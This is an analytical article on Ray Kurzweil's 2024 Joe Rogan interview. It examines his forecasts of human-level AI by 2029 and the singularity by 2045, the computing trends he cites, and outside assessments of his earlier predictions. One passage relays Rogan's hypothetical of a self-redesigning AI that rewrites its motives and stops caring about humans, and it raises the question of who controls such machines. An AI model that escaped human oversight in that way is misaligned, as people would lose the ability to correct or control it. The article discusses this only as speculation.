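# Ray Kurzweil on the Joe Rogan Experience in 2024: his forecast of human-level AI by 2029

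## What Kurzweil told Joe Rogan

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has forecast since 1999 that artificial intelligence (AI) will reach human level by 2029. He repeated the forecast on 12 March 2024 on the Joe Rogan Experience, an American podcast, saying that AI was not there yet but that "by 2029 it will match any person". Cuthbertson (2024), in *Google’s AI prophet fast tracks singularity prediction*, quoted the sentence in the *Independent* the next day. The conversation was episode 2117 and lasted 123 minutes, according to TheTVDB's *#2117* (2024). Kurzweil had a book to promote, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which came out on 25 June.

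Kurzweil was 76 and by his own count had worked in AI for 61 years, starting with a program that analyzed music by Mozart or Chopin and wrote melodies in the same style. Leo Laporte, who interviewed him a year later (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*, 2025), also credits him with a machine that reads print aloud to blind people and with the Kurzweil synthesizer. Google co-founder Larry Page hired him in 2012, and Rogan listed his title there as "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary" in the notes to *#2117*.

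Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do whatever people can do. The phrase doesn't specify which people, though the choice matters a good deal. In the narrower Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Large language models, such as GPT-4, are AI systems that learn to predict text and can then answer questions and write code. Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean the point, which he puts in 2045, when people who have merged with AI will have a million times today's human intelligence. Other writers, including Cuthbertson in his report, use the word for a runaway "intelligence explosion" among machines.

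### The forecast in his own terms

Kurzweil's 2029 claim came out of a conversation about AI art, which began with his hand-painted suspenders. He said that AI's pictures were not yet as good as people's but would be. Rogan asked what would happen once AI surpassed human creativity. According to Swell AI's *Transcript for #2117*, Kurzweil answered that AI would not stop at matching one human: "It's going to match all humans." He said it would do everything any human can do, and would play the board game Go better than any human. Rogan replied that AI had already shown this.

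This is a very high bar, because the machine must match the best chemist at chemistry and the best songwriter at songwriting. An AI equal to an average adult at everything would fall short, and so would one that outdid every mathematician but drew worse than a good illustrator. Taken literally, the words also cover surgery and plumbing. Kurzweil's examples were art, music and Go, and it is unclear from that exchange whether he meant manual skill too.

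Rogan remarked that 2029 was only a few years off. Kurzweil replied that people now thought him conservative, since some expected human-level AI within a year or two. Elon Musk, replying to him on X, was one of them. Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in 1999. FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* quotes him as saying that people then found it "totally crazy", and that experts at a Stanford conference expected it to take a century.

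Rogan wondered whether AGI would rise above ideology and judge matters objectively. Kurzweil said it eventually would, but he would call a system AGI even if it did not, because humans are also swayed by the people around them. His 2029 machine therefore has to match the most able humans, but it may still be biased. Later in the conversation, he said that language models were already very close to what the brain can do and would get there "like within a year", which is harder to reconcile with his 2029 forecast. He had earlier compared the number of connections in a model with the number in a brain, so he was probably talking about size rather than skill, but he did not say so to Rogan.

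Kurzweil also told Rogan that by 2029 people would reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least a year of life expectancy for each year that passes. He put the current gain at about four months a year. He soon became less definite about this date, though he kept 2029 for human-level AI. In June 2024, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he placed the longevity threshold between 2029 and 2035. By October he was saying "around 2032" to Peter Diamandis, his co-founder at Singularity University, in an interview that appears in LifeArchitect's collection of transcripts, *Ray Kurzweil*.

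Kurzweil told Rogan that intelligence would increase a millionfold by 2045, mostly in what he called "the computer part of ourselves". He expected people to back up their minds, and somewhat later their bodies, much as a phone backs up its data. Rogan asked when people would begin to physically merge with computers and what the first version would do. Kurzweil talked about language models instead. When pressed, he said that Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, could help people who had lost their speech but was too slow to extend a healthy mind, and that something faster had "got to be by 2045". He gave that date as an outer limit and never described the first product.

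Kurzweil has held to his date for the merger far more firmly than to any account of how it would happen. He told Rogan that he was not sure a device outside the head could work and had been assuming "that you actually go in". Seven months later he told Diamandis to expect tiny robots in the brain in the 2030s. In the Laporte interview, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Interview with Ray Kurzweil* (2025) dates to March 2025, he said that the merger would not require surgery. TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, the network's summary of that conversation, adds that users would not have to wear anything either.

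### One date, several standards

Kurzweil's wording of the forecast has varied, and he has not always said "any person". In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he named 2029 as the year "when computers will pass the Turing test". Three months after the Rogan episode, he told Science Friday that his 1999 forecast had covered both the Turing test and AGI, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do". In October 2024 he returned to the stricter version, telling Diamandis that human-level AI would equal or beat any human at whatever that human could do, not just perform at a level typical of one human. Speaking to Laporte, he defined AGI as a system that can do "what an expert in every field can do all at the same time".

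The Turing test requires the least ability from the machine, because the judge compares it with a person who need not be good at anything in particular. Kurzweil admitted to Laporte that the test "is not very well defined" and that, by some accounts, language models had already passed it. He expected people to argue about this for about five years, starting around then, and everyone to be convinced by 2029. He also found it odd that a machine has to play dumb to pass, since its speed would otherwise give it away. A friend of his had spent four days comparing two books, and a language model did the same job in 40 seconds and, the friend thought, did it better. To pass, a machine also needs a consistent personality, which Kurzweil thought the models still lacked. A mediocre but charming system could therefore pass the test when one that outdoes specialists at their own work fails.

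"Anything a human can do" comes next, if "a human" means an ordinary one, because it requires breadth but not great skill. The expert wording Kurzweil gave Laporte requires both, though a competent cardiologist is an expert without necessarily being the best alive. The version Rogan heard therefore requires the highest level of skill. The expert wording is harder in another respect, because "all at the same time" requires one system to have all the skills. A loose reading of "AI will match any person" could count a large enough collection of separate programs, such as one that wins at Go and another that predicts the shapes of proteins, each of which might beat every human at its own task.

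Kurzweil does not seem to see much difference between these four standards. He told Laporte that AGI was "actually the same prediction" as the Turing test, and a moment later spoke of matching "the best human capability", as if matching an expert were the same as matching the best human. The gap between the two could be years. His wording has mostly become more demanding since 2022, so it would be unfair to accuse him of relaxing his standard as the deadline approaches. But a forecaster with four standards and one date can claim to be right when only the easiest is met. The fair way to read his forecast is by the standard he gave Rogan and repeated to Diamandis, which is matching the best human in every field.

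### Jobs, rivals and control

Rogan spent much of the two hours on what such machines would do to people. Kurzweil himself brought up the threat to programming jobs. He said language models could already write code, though not as well as a real expert, and gave programming "a few years" as a career. He said people saw the machines as competition, but he saw them as an addition to our own intelligence, first in the phone and later in the brain. His favourite comparison was with a mouse, which would not ask to go back once it had become as clever as a human.

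Kurzweil pointed to history as reassurance about jobs. Two centuries ago the Luddites smashed textile machines because they feared losing their work, and many of those jobs did disappear. But new industries followed that nobody could have named in advance, and Americans now earn about ten times as much per person, after inflation, as they did a hundred years ago. That figure is an average over a country and a century, so it would do little to reassure a programmer who loses a job in 2027. Kurzweil partly conceded this when he said that, to someone in that position, AI is "gonna feel like it's competition".

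Rogan tried again, using film as his example. He said the producer Tyler Perry had stopped work on an $800 million studio after seeing Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Kurzweil asked whether Rogan would want to get rid of the capability. Rogan said no, but added that camera crews and actors were going to be very upset. Kurzweil answered that Sora would improve and was a new art form. They did not discuss how the crews would make a living. Kurzweil was more forthcoming about jobs elsewhere. He told Science Friday that the speed of change was his chief concern, since the railways had taken decades to destroy jobs and AI would do so faster. He told Diamandis that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would arrive in the 2030s.

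Kurzweil's answers about an AGI race were weaker. Rogan asked who was ahead, how much money was behind them, and what would happen if China or Russia got there first. Kurzweil said that although the knowledge needed to build language models and their chips was widespread, the United States was well ahead of China. He didn't address the money. When Rogan asked how large an advantage a superpower would have if it alone possessed AGI, Kurzweil replied that it is better to be intelligent than stupid, which is true but doesn't indicate how large the advantage would be. Asked whether the first owner could use AGI to sabotage everyone else's attempts, he said yes, if that was the owner's goal.

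Rogan then asked Kurzweil for his main worry. Kurzweil said that people with "a destructive idea of how to use these capabilities" might gain control of them. He then turned to nuclear weapons, which he said some of the worst people in the world control. In 1945, after two bombs within a week, he said, everyone would have put the chance of eighty years without another at zero, yet nearly eighty years had passed without one.

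Rogan raised a good objection. Nuclear peace has depended on each side fearing the other's retaliation, and a sole owner of AGI would have nobody to fear. Rogan pointed out that the United States dropped its two atomic bombs when no other country had any. Kurzweil agreed that this kind of thing concerned him, then moved to the benefits, saying that anyone who wants to live indefinitely needs this technology. Later he suggested that more democracy would mean less war, and he granted that AI, like the hydrogen bomb, could produce something very bad. So his optimism was a judgement about the odds, and he offered no mechanism that would keep a destructive owner in check.

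Kurzweil was least convincing on privacy. Rogan argued that spyware such as Pegasus can get into anyone's phone, and that companies like Google, Kurzweil's employer, profit from the data they collect. Kurzweil insisted that engineers know how to build perfect privacy. Rogan asked, "How do we do it?" After about ten seconds, Kurzweil said that if phones did not have it now, they should.

Rogan and Kurzweil also discussed whether people would control the machines at all. Rogan imagined an intelligence that redesigns itself, discards human emotion as the root of war and crime, and loses interest in people. Kurzweil disagreed. He said the new being is "going to be ourselves" and that people would build it to have better music, better art and better relationships. Rogan kept asking why it would want any of those once it could rewrite its own motives, and Kurzweil called that "an interesting philosophical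 problem".

Kurzweil's confidence here depends on humans merging with AI, which he expects to happen only after AI matches the best humans in 2029. He expects the connection to the brain at some point in the 2030s and the millionfold gain in 2045. For some years at least, machines as capable as anyone alive would exist outside us, and this was the period that worried Rogan. Diamandis asked that October why the singularity should come so long after human-level AI. Kurzweil answered that the world already has humans in it, so adding more, even artificial ones, "amplifies us" without changing what we are. He did not say who would be in charge of the artificial ones in the meantime.

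## Why he expects it by 2029

Kurzweil bases his forecast on a chart he has updated for more than forty years. It plots the price-performance of computation since 1939, meaning how many calculations per second one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Each step up the vertical axis is a tenfold increase, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

Kurzweil argues that computing per dollar has grown exponentially whatever the hardware, and will go on growing. He concludes that enough computing to match a human brain must become cheap, and that the software to use it will follow. He gave Rogan only the first and last steps of this argument. The steps in between are in his books and in a talk he gave in July 2006 to the AAAI, an American society for AI research. In its title, he promised AI able to pass the Turing test within a quarter of a century, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal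 (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*.

### The chart and its arithmetic

Kurzweil told Rogan that a dollar bought about 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 35 billion now, which he called a 20-quadrillion-fold increase. Those two figures give a 5-quadrillion-fold increase. The larger multiple probably belongs to a different machine, because he has elsewhere credited a Google computer with 130 billion calculations per second, which is close to 20 quadrillion times the 1939 figure. The error hardly matters, because a 5-quadrillion-fold increase is about 52 doublings, or one every 19 months over 84 years, and multiplying it by four adds only two more.

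Automatic transcripts have garbled the starting figure. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, which appears in *Ray Kurzweil*, the figures are 0.00007 calculations per second per dollar for 1939 and 0.00005 for today's Nvidia chip, which would mean computing had become more expensive. But he also put the total gain at 75 quadrillion, and he has said elsewhere that the Nvidia chip performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. Dividing the chip's figure by the total gain gives 0.0000067 for 1939, so the figure of 0.000007 is sound. A doubling time of 14 years is sometimes attributed to him, but it would allow only six doublings since 1939, a 64-fold gain. It is probably 1.4 years with the decimal point lost.

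Independent estimates support the long-run pace of growth, but not the smoothness Kurzweil claims for it. The economist William Nordhaus, in *The Progress of Computing*, found that computer power grew by close to 50 percent a year from 1940 to 2002, doubling about every 20 months. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes an analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which growth in computing power per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to a tenfold gain every three and a half years. Growth seemed to have slowed again by 2017, when AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* estimated that the cheapest hardware prices were falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century.

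Kurzweil has defenders on this point. One defense, *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, adds a 2023 graphics card to his old plot and finds the trend from 1900 essentially unbroken. It argues that analyses finding a doubling every two or three years are a poor guide to the future. Both sides can be right about the past, since a slow decade barely shows on a chart covering a century. But the 2029 forecast depends on the five years after the Rogan interview. Computing becomes about nine times cheaper over that period at Kurzweil's pace, compared with two or three times cheaper at the 2017 pace.

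Kurzweil expects the trend to continue because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress speeds up. When one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another replaces it, as vacuum tubes replaced relays, and transistors and then integrated circuits replaced tubes. He told the AAAI audience that technology is like molecules, which move unpredictably one at a time but behave predictably in large numbers. To critics who brought up Australia's rabbits, whose numbers could not grow exponentially forever, he replied that limits exist but are "not very limiting".

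The comparison with gas molecules makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a gas contains trillions of trillions of molecules and the chart covers three changes of hardware. In 2006 he expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next, and Chao and Aggarwal report that he said it was already working. The chips that train today's models are still integrated circuits. So the law is a well-supported observation about the past with a plausible mechanism, but it can't guarantee that the trend will continue over any particular five years.

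### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

To get a date from the chart, Kurzweil needed to estimate how much computing a brain does. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gave 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used 10^16 as the amount needed to reproduce what the brain does, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much by the early 2020s. He allowed most of another decade for the software, which brought him to 2029.

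The hardware is behind that schedule. At the 35 billion calculations per dollar he gave Rogan, 10^16 calculations per second would cost about $290,000. With the Nvidia chip in his later talks, it would cost about $20,000. Even the lower price is too high for a household, but an AI company can easily afford it, so the delay barely weakens the forecast. His estimate of the brain's computing power is a weaker part of the argument. Nobody knows whether one signal across one connection equals one calculation or a thousand, and a thousandfold increase would take about ten doublings, or 16 years at the chart's pace.

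The 2005 book derives the 2045 date in a similar way. Kurzweil rounded the human population up to 10 billion, which gave 10^26 calculations per second for all human brains combined. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. Spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add a billion times the intelligence of everyone alive in 2005. He considered this a big enough break to call the singularity.

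This no longer works on his own chart. The Nvidia chip gives about 5 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000. Thirteen more doublings by 2045 would bring that to about 4 × 10^18, still too low by a factor of more than 20 million. In the book, he assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking, but it has not shrunk much in 84 years. He now promises a millionfold gain by 2045, which is a smaller target but would still take 20 doublings, or about 30 years. Kurzweil could reasonably reply that better software multiplies the gains from hardware, as he said in Barcelona, and that the two together might still meet the 2045 date. The date would then depend on software, which the chart doesn't show.

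### Where the software comes from

The most serious objection to Kurzweil's argument is that cheap hardware doesn't by itself produce the software needed for intelligence. A 1999 chess program would run much faster on a 2026 chip, but it still couldn't read. The chart doesn't show how more computing power would lead to intelligence.

In 2006, Kurzweil proposed reaching human-level AI by copying the brain. He said that the spatial resolution of brain models and the amount of data about the brain were both doubling every year, and that researchers would turn the data into working simulations. One group had already simulated part of the cerebellum, with 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses (the connections between neurons). He also argued that the brain's design must be manageable, because the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, which is smaller than many computer programs.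 The genome's size shows that a short recipe for a brain exists, given a cell to decode it and a body for the brain to grow in, but it is of little use in predicting how long people will take to find a recipe for intelligence that runs on chips.

The software came from training large language models on enormous amounts of text, not from brain scans, which Kurzweil had wrongly expected to be the main source. The models' designers took little more from the brain than the general idea of a network. In his 2006 talk, Kurzweil also named ordinary AI research as a source of designs, and he remarked that methods borrowed from the brain gave good results even when nobody understood how they worked. He was right that software would arrive once computing was plentiful. Training a large network turns computing into software, since people write the learning procedure and the computer finds the billions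 of numbers that make the network useful.

Two analyses from November 2026 suggest that better hardware speeds up software progress but does not produce it alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that researchers need computers to find out which of their ideas work. One model he uses makes software progress proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45. With the same researchers, ten times the computing would make progress almost three times as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many improved methods give little benefit in small training runs and a large one in big runs. In his made-up example, the same design saves a tenth of the computing at one scale and three quarters of it at another. Cheaper hardware can therefore make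 an old idea worth using.

Kurzweil's favourite example of computers doing inventive work is less convincing. "We found the COVID vaccine in two days", he said in Barcelona, while discussing AI tools that design mRNA sequences. Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence within about two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and it used software to refine the sequence. But years of laboratory work on related coronaviruses had already identified the spike protein as the target and found the changes that hold it in the right shape.

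### What has driven progress since 2024

Cheaper chips, more spending on chips, and better methods could all have improved AI since the Rogan interview. Kurzweil's chart covers only the first. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every 19 months, it would grow a little over threefold in the 33 months from March 2024 to December 2026.

Spending has grown much faster. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by You's colleague Emberson, estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Kurzweil's line accounts for a factor of about 1.5 a year. If AI chips have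 improved at roughly that pace, the rest, which is more than a doubling every year, came from buying more of them. Growth in purchases has slowed since 2023, though. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by You, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

Counting calculations per second may also understate what newer chips can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) rose 4.6-fold while calculations per second rose 2.6-fold.

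Better methods have probably mattered most. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and they measure it by how much less computing a given level of ability needs each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as

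C = k log F + b

where k is the benefit of extra computing and b is the quality of the methods. Within a family of models that share one training recipe, only F changes, so the slope gives k. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Reaching the same capability a year later therefore took e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less computing.

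That estimate is shaky. Results for the three families ranged from no saving to a fifty-fold saving a year, and the method assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which Davidson doubts. The central figures are still informative. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues calculate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3. If so, slightly more than half of the progress came from methods, and the rest came from cheaper chips and bigger budgets.

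Later evidence from inside the companies points the same way. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports his conclusion that algorithmic progress has been the main source of the growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, though the largest may have used more, as one reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes.

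Some of Kaplan's comparisons hold the base model almost constant. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly equal losses and scored 127 and 149. The gains came after pretraining, largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of improvement to April 2024, a month after Kurzweil spoke to Rogan, and links it to the same technique. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing.

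Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it. This is close to the claim Kurzweil's argument depends on. Abundant computing let companies find better methods, which contributed more to progress than the chips did. But the computing was abundant mainly because investors paid for it, and investment can grow much faster than price-performance for a few years and can also stop. Kurzweil's general expectation of falling prices looks better when the price is measured per finished piece of work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology.

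### Connections and hallucinations

Kurzweil also compared language models with the brain by number of connections instead of calculations per second. He told Rogan that the models had about 400 billion connections and the brain "about a trillion", so models would catch up within a year. His own 1999 estimate for the brain was a hundred times higher, at 100 trillion, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. In 2003, the Danish neuroscientist Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 150 trillion synapses by itself. By these estimates, a model with 400 billion connections is 250 to 375 times too small. Even if models doubled in size every year, they would need eight or nine years to catch up.

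The comparison would prove little even with the right numbers. A model's connections are its parameters, each a single number that multiplies a signal and normally stays fixed after training. A synapse is a living junction whose strength changes with use, over periods from milliseconds to years, and whose effect depends on timing and on the chemicals around it. Imitating one synapse may take many parameters. But a model may not need to imitate synapses to write good code, just as an aircraft doesn't need feathers. Either way, the number of connections can't be used to predict when a model will match a person. Kurzweil's mistake therefore weakens his forecast less than it first appears to, because the forecast doesn't depend on the trillion figure.

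Kurzweil was also optimistic about hallucinations, false answers that a language model presents as true. He told Rogan that models invent answers when they lack the information, and that more data and storage would fix this. He also said models should learn to say they do not know. A year later, in Barcelona, he said hallucinations were becoming much less frequent, but he gave no figures.

More data helps because it leaves a model with fewer questions to guess at. But no dataset covers every question, so a model still has to respond in some way to the ones it can't answer.

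If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly and makes up answers to half of the rest, it gives false answers to 10 percent of questions, and the user cannot tell which ones. If it responded "I don't know" to those questions instead, the false answers would disappear without any new data. Kurzweil's second remedy, teaching models to respond this way, was therefore the better one, though it works only as far as a model can detect when its answer is uncertain.

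## How good his record is

Kurzweil defended his 2029 date to Rogan by describing the Stanford conference, where, he said, several hundred experts had thought human-level AI would take 100 years. He didn't give Rogan an accuracy score, but elsewhere he and his admirers often say that 86 percent of the predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were correct. Both the story and the score need checking.

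### The Stanford conference

The event was probably a public symposium at Stanford on 1 April 2000. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organized it under the title "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", which echoed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec both spoke there.

Moravec's talk fits poorly with Kurzweil's story, because at least one other expert on the stage had a date close to Kurzweil's. Moravec expected robots with roughly a lizard's abilities by about 2010, then robots that learn like mice, and eventually robots that reason abstractly. He thought all this would take thirty or forty years, and remarked that the other speakers had all been talking about a similar time scale. He disagreed with Kurzweil about the method, since Kurzweil wanted to reverse-engineer the brain.

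Moravec spoke before the panel discussion, so he can't have been describing everyone on the program. The audience may have been far more skeptical, but there is no known poll of it. The claim of a 100-year consensus relies on Kurzweil's memory, which the "2100" in the title, a century away, may have influenced. Even if he remembers correctly, the story shows only that he was bolder than his peers, which was also true of many people whose forecasts failed.

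### How Kurzweil reached 86 percent

The 86 percent comes from Kurzweil's own review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). He counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the 1999 book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent.

Kurzweil marked a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he thought it was only a few years off. He considered this fair because the book made its forecasts by decade. By the same standard, human-level AI that arrived in 2032 would count as a success for his 2029 forecast. These predictions add only eight points to his score, though. The other 78 come from predictions he marked entirely correct, so most of the score depends on how generously he read his own words.

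Kurzweil interpreted his predictions very generously. The book had said that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. He argued that this was not false, because makers of image sensors and some other specialized chips already stacked their circuits. Yet he cited analysts who expected chips made with one of the main stacking techniques to reach 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015.

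The total also depends on how he divides up the text. In an earlier count of the same book, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he found 108 predictions for 2009 and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, which together make 94 percent.

Kurzweil had a fair complaint about his critics. One of them listed three accurate predictions and five false ones but left out nearly all the rest. Anyone can make a forecaster look foolish that way, so it would be better for people other than Kurzweil to score all his predictions.

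### What outside scorers found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organized the most careful assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers worked through in random order. They rated statements on a five-point scale from true to false, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. One volunteer rated all 172 and the others rated as many as they could, for a total of 531 ratings: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 undecided. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, gave harsher ratings, but these were neither blinded nor randomized.

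Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he kept the five-point scale and the random order, this time with 105 statements. Thirty-four people submitted 3,078 judgments.

Software engineer Dan Luu, working alone, was much stricter in *Futurist predictions*. He used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions as it stood when Peter Diamandis cited it to support the 86 percent figure. Luu set aside the predictions he thought too vague to judge and required every part of the others to be true. Four of 59 passed, or seven of 62 if the borderline cases count.

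| Scorer | Target year | Sample | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 predictions | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil* | 2009 | 531 judgments on 172 statements | 43% | 46% |
| Youtopia group in *Assessing Kurzweil* | 2009 | The same statements | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 3,078 judgments on 105 statements | 24% | 65% |
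| Luu | Mostly 2009 and 2019 | 59 predictions | 7% | 93% |

Much of the gap comes from how the scorers interpret the same few words. Kurzweil had predicted computer displays that project images directly onto the eye. He marked this correct because a US Army brigade used such displays and the Japanese company NEC had a version built into glasses. He pointed out that he had never said they would be common. Luu marked Wikipedia's version, which describes displays built into eyeglasses, as wrong. He argued that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so a few specialized uses ten years later could not make the prediction a success. Luu's argument is stronger, because if a handful of users is enough, the prediction was very nearly true when Kurzweil made it.

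The prediction about jewelry was also hard to score. The book said that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Kurzweil counted phones in shirt pockets and iPod nanos that people wore as pins. Luu marked a related prediction wrong, that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because only the book-sized ones had arrived. Armstrong had asked his volunteers to consider whether a prediction would have been useful to someone planning in 1999. The jewelry prediction would not have been useful to a jeweler, who would have lost money by planning for computerized brooches.

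Splitting sentences also helps Kurzweil by giving him credit for predicting that something would stay the same. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though most local roads would still be conventional. A volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* had marked the first half false and the second half true.

Luu's score of 7 percent is too harsh to measure Kurzweil's foresight. It relies on a Wikipedia list that paraphrases the predictions and mixes those from the 1999 book with those from an older one. Luu also left out the prediction that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second by 2009, which he conceded was technically true but thought was a meaningless measure. Leaving it out excludes the kind of prediction Kurzweil makes best. No futurist Luu scored got more than 10 percent.

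Luu also objects to Armstrong's totals. Adding up all the votes gives extra weight to statements that more people rated, and it hides disagreement about each one. If the ratings for each 2019 statement are averaged instead, only three of the 105 come out as true. But averaging pulls the results toward the middle, and only 32 come out as plainly false. Skipped statements matter little for 2019, because 24 of the 34 assessors rated every statement. They matter more for 2009, because most of the nine assessors rated only a fraction of the statements.

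Armstrong's figures are still the best available, because several people judged the full set by the same rules. By those figures, between 30 and 43 percent of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions were right, as were about 24 percent of his twenty-year predictions. Alex Knapp of *Forbes* also found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong, according to The New Atlantis, which points to Kurzweil's forecast of "continued economic expansion" in what turned out to be a recession year.

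None of this compares Kurzweil with another informed person writing in 1999. Armstrong thought 30 percent was well above chance and suspected most people's predictions for 2019 would have been a lot worse. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. That seems right, and is a reason for someone else to judge the 2029 forecast.

### What the 1999 book said about AI

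In the book, Kurzweil predicted that people would be speculating about the Turing test in 2009. He expected widespread reports by 2019 of computers passing it, though not in rigorous tests. By 2029, he expected machines to pass routinely, but he thought people would still argue about how machine intelligence compared with human intelligence.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 was a good one. In 2014 the organizers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the Turing test, and many AI researchers dismissed the result, which is more or less what he had described. He can fairly say that he has named 2029 since 1999, but his original forecast for that year was weaker than the one Rogan heard. He predicted that machines would routinely pass the Turing test, which would leave more room for argument than a machine that clearly matched the best human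 in every field.

The hardware forecasts in the same chapters were badly wrong. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 computer would match the brain, at 20 million billion calculations per second. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion per second, about 1,800 times too slow. A good graphics card would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. For 2029, he predicted in the book that $1,000 would buy the power of a thousand brains. Even if computing keeps getting cheaper at the pace of his chart, $1,000 will buy less than a thousandth of that.

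AI companies can afford computing that households cannot, so human-level AI could still arrive by 2029 even though Kurzweil's reasons for that date were partly wrong. Forecasters are sometimes right because two errors cancel out, which gives us less reason to trust their next date, in this case 2045.

### Longevity and energy

Kurzweil has repeatedly pushed back his forecast date for longevity escape velocity. In the 1999 book he predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019 and reach 120 by 2029. Future and Cosmos compares the first figure with the actual 78.9 years in the United States. In a 2001 essay that Luu quotes, Kurzweil wrote that medicine would be adding more than a year of life every year "within ten years", so by 2011. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, which he repeated to Rogan. Within months of that interview he had moved it to around 2032, a delay of about 21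 years in the 23 years since the essay.

His measure is remaining life expectancy, not life expectancy at birth. At escape velocity, a 60-year-old who can expect another 23 years would still expect another 23 at 61. Nothing like this is happening. American life expectancy at birth rose from 76.7 years in 1999 to 78.9 in 2019, a little over a month per year. It fell sharply in the pandemic and was back to about 79 in 2024.

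The gain in life expectancy that Kurzweil quoted to Rogan, four months a year, is close to the worldwide figure Luu gives for the early 2000s, 0.3 years per year. But Luu points out that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, as fewer people died young. A country can make the gain from ending childhood deaths from measles only once, and doing so doesn't help 90-year-olds live longer.

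Kurzweil expects medicine to speed up because it has become an information technology. He wrote in his 2010 review that researchers could design treatments on computers and test them on biological simulators whose scale and precision were doubling every year. AI may well find drugs faster, but to show that a drug adds ten years to people's lives, researchers have to wait for the people who take it to grow old. Unless regulators and doctors come to trust simulations in place of trials, 2032 looks far too early.

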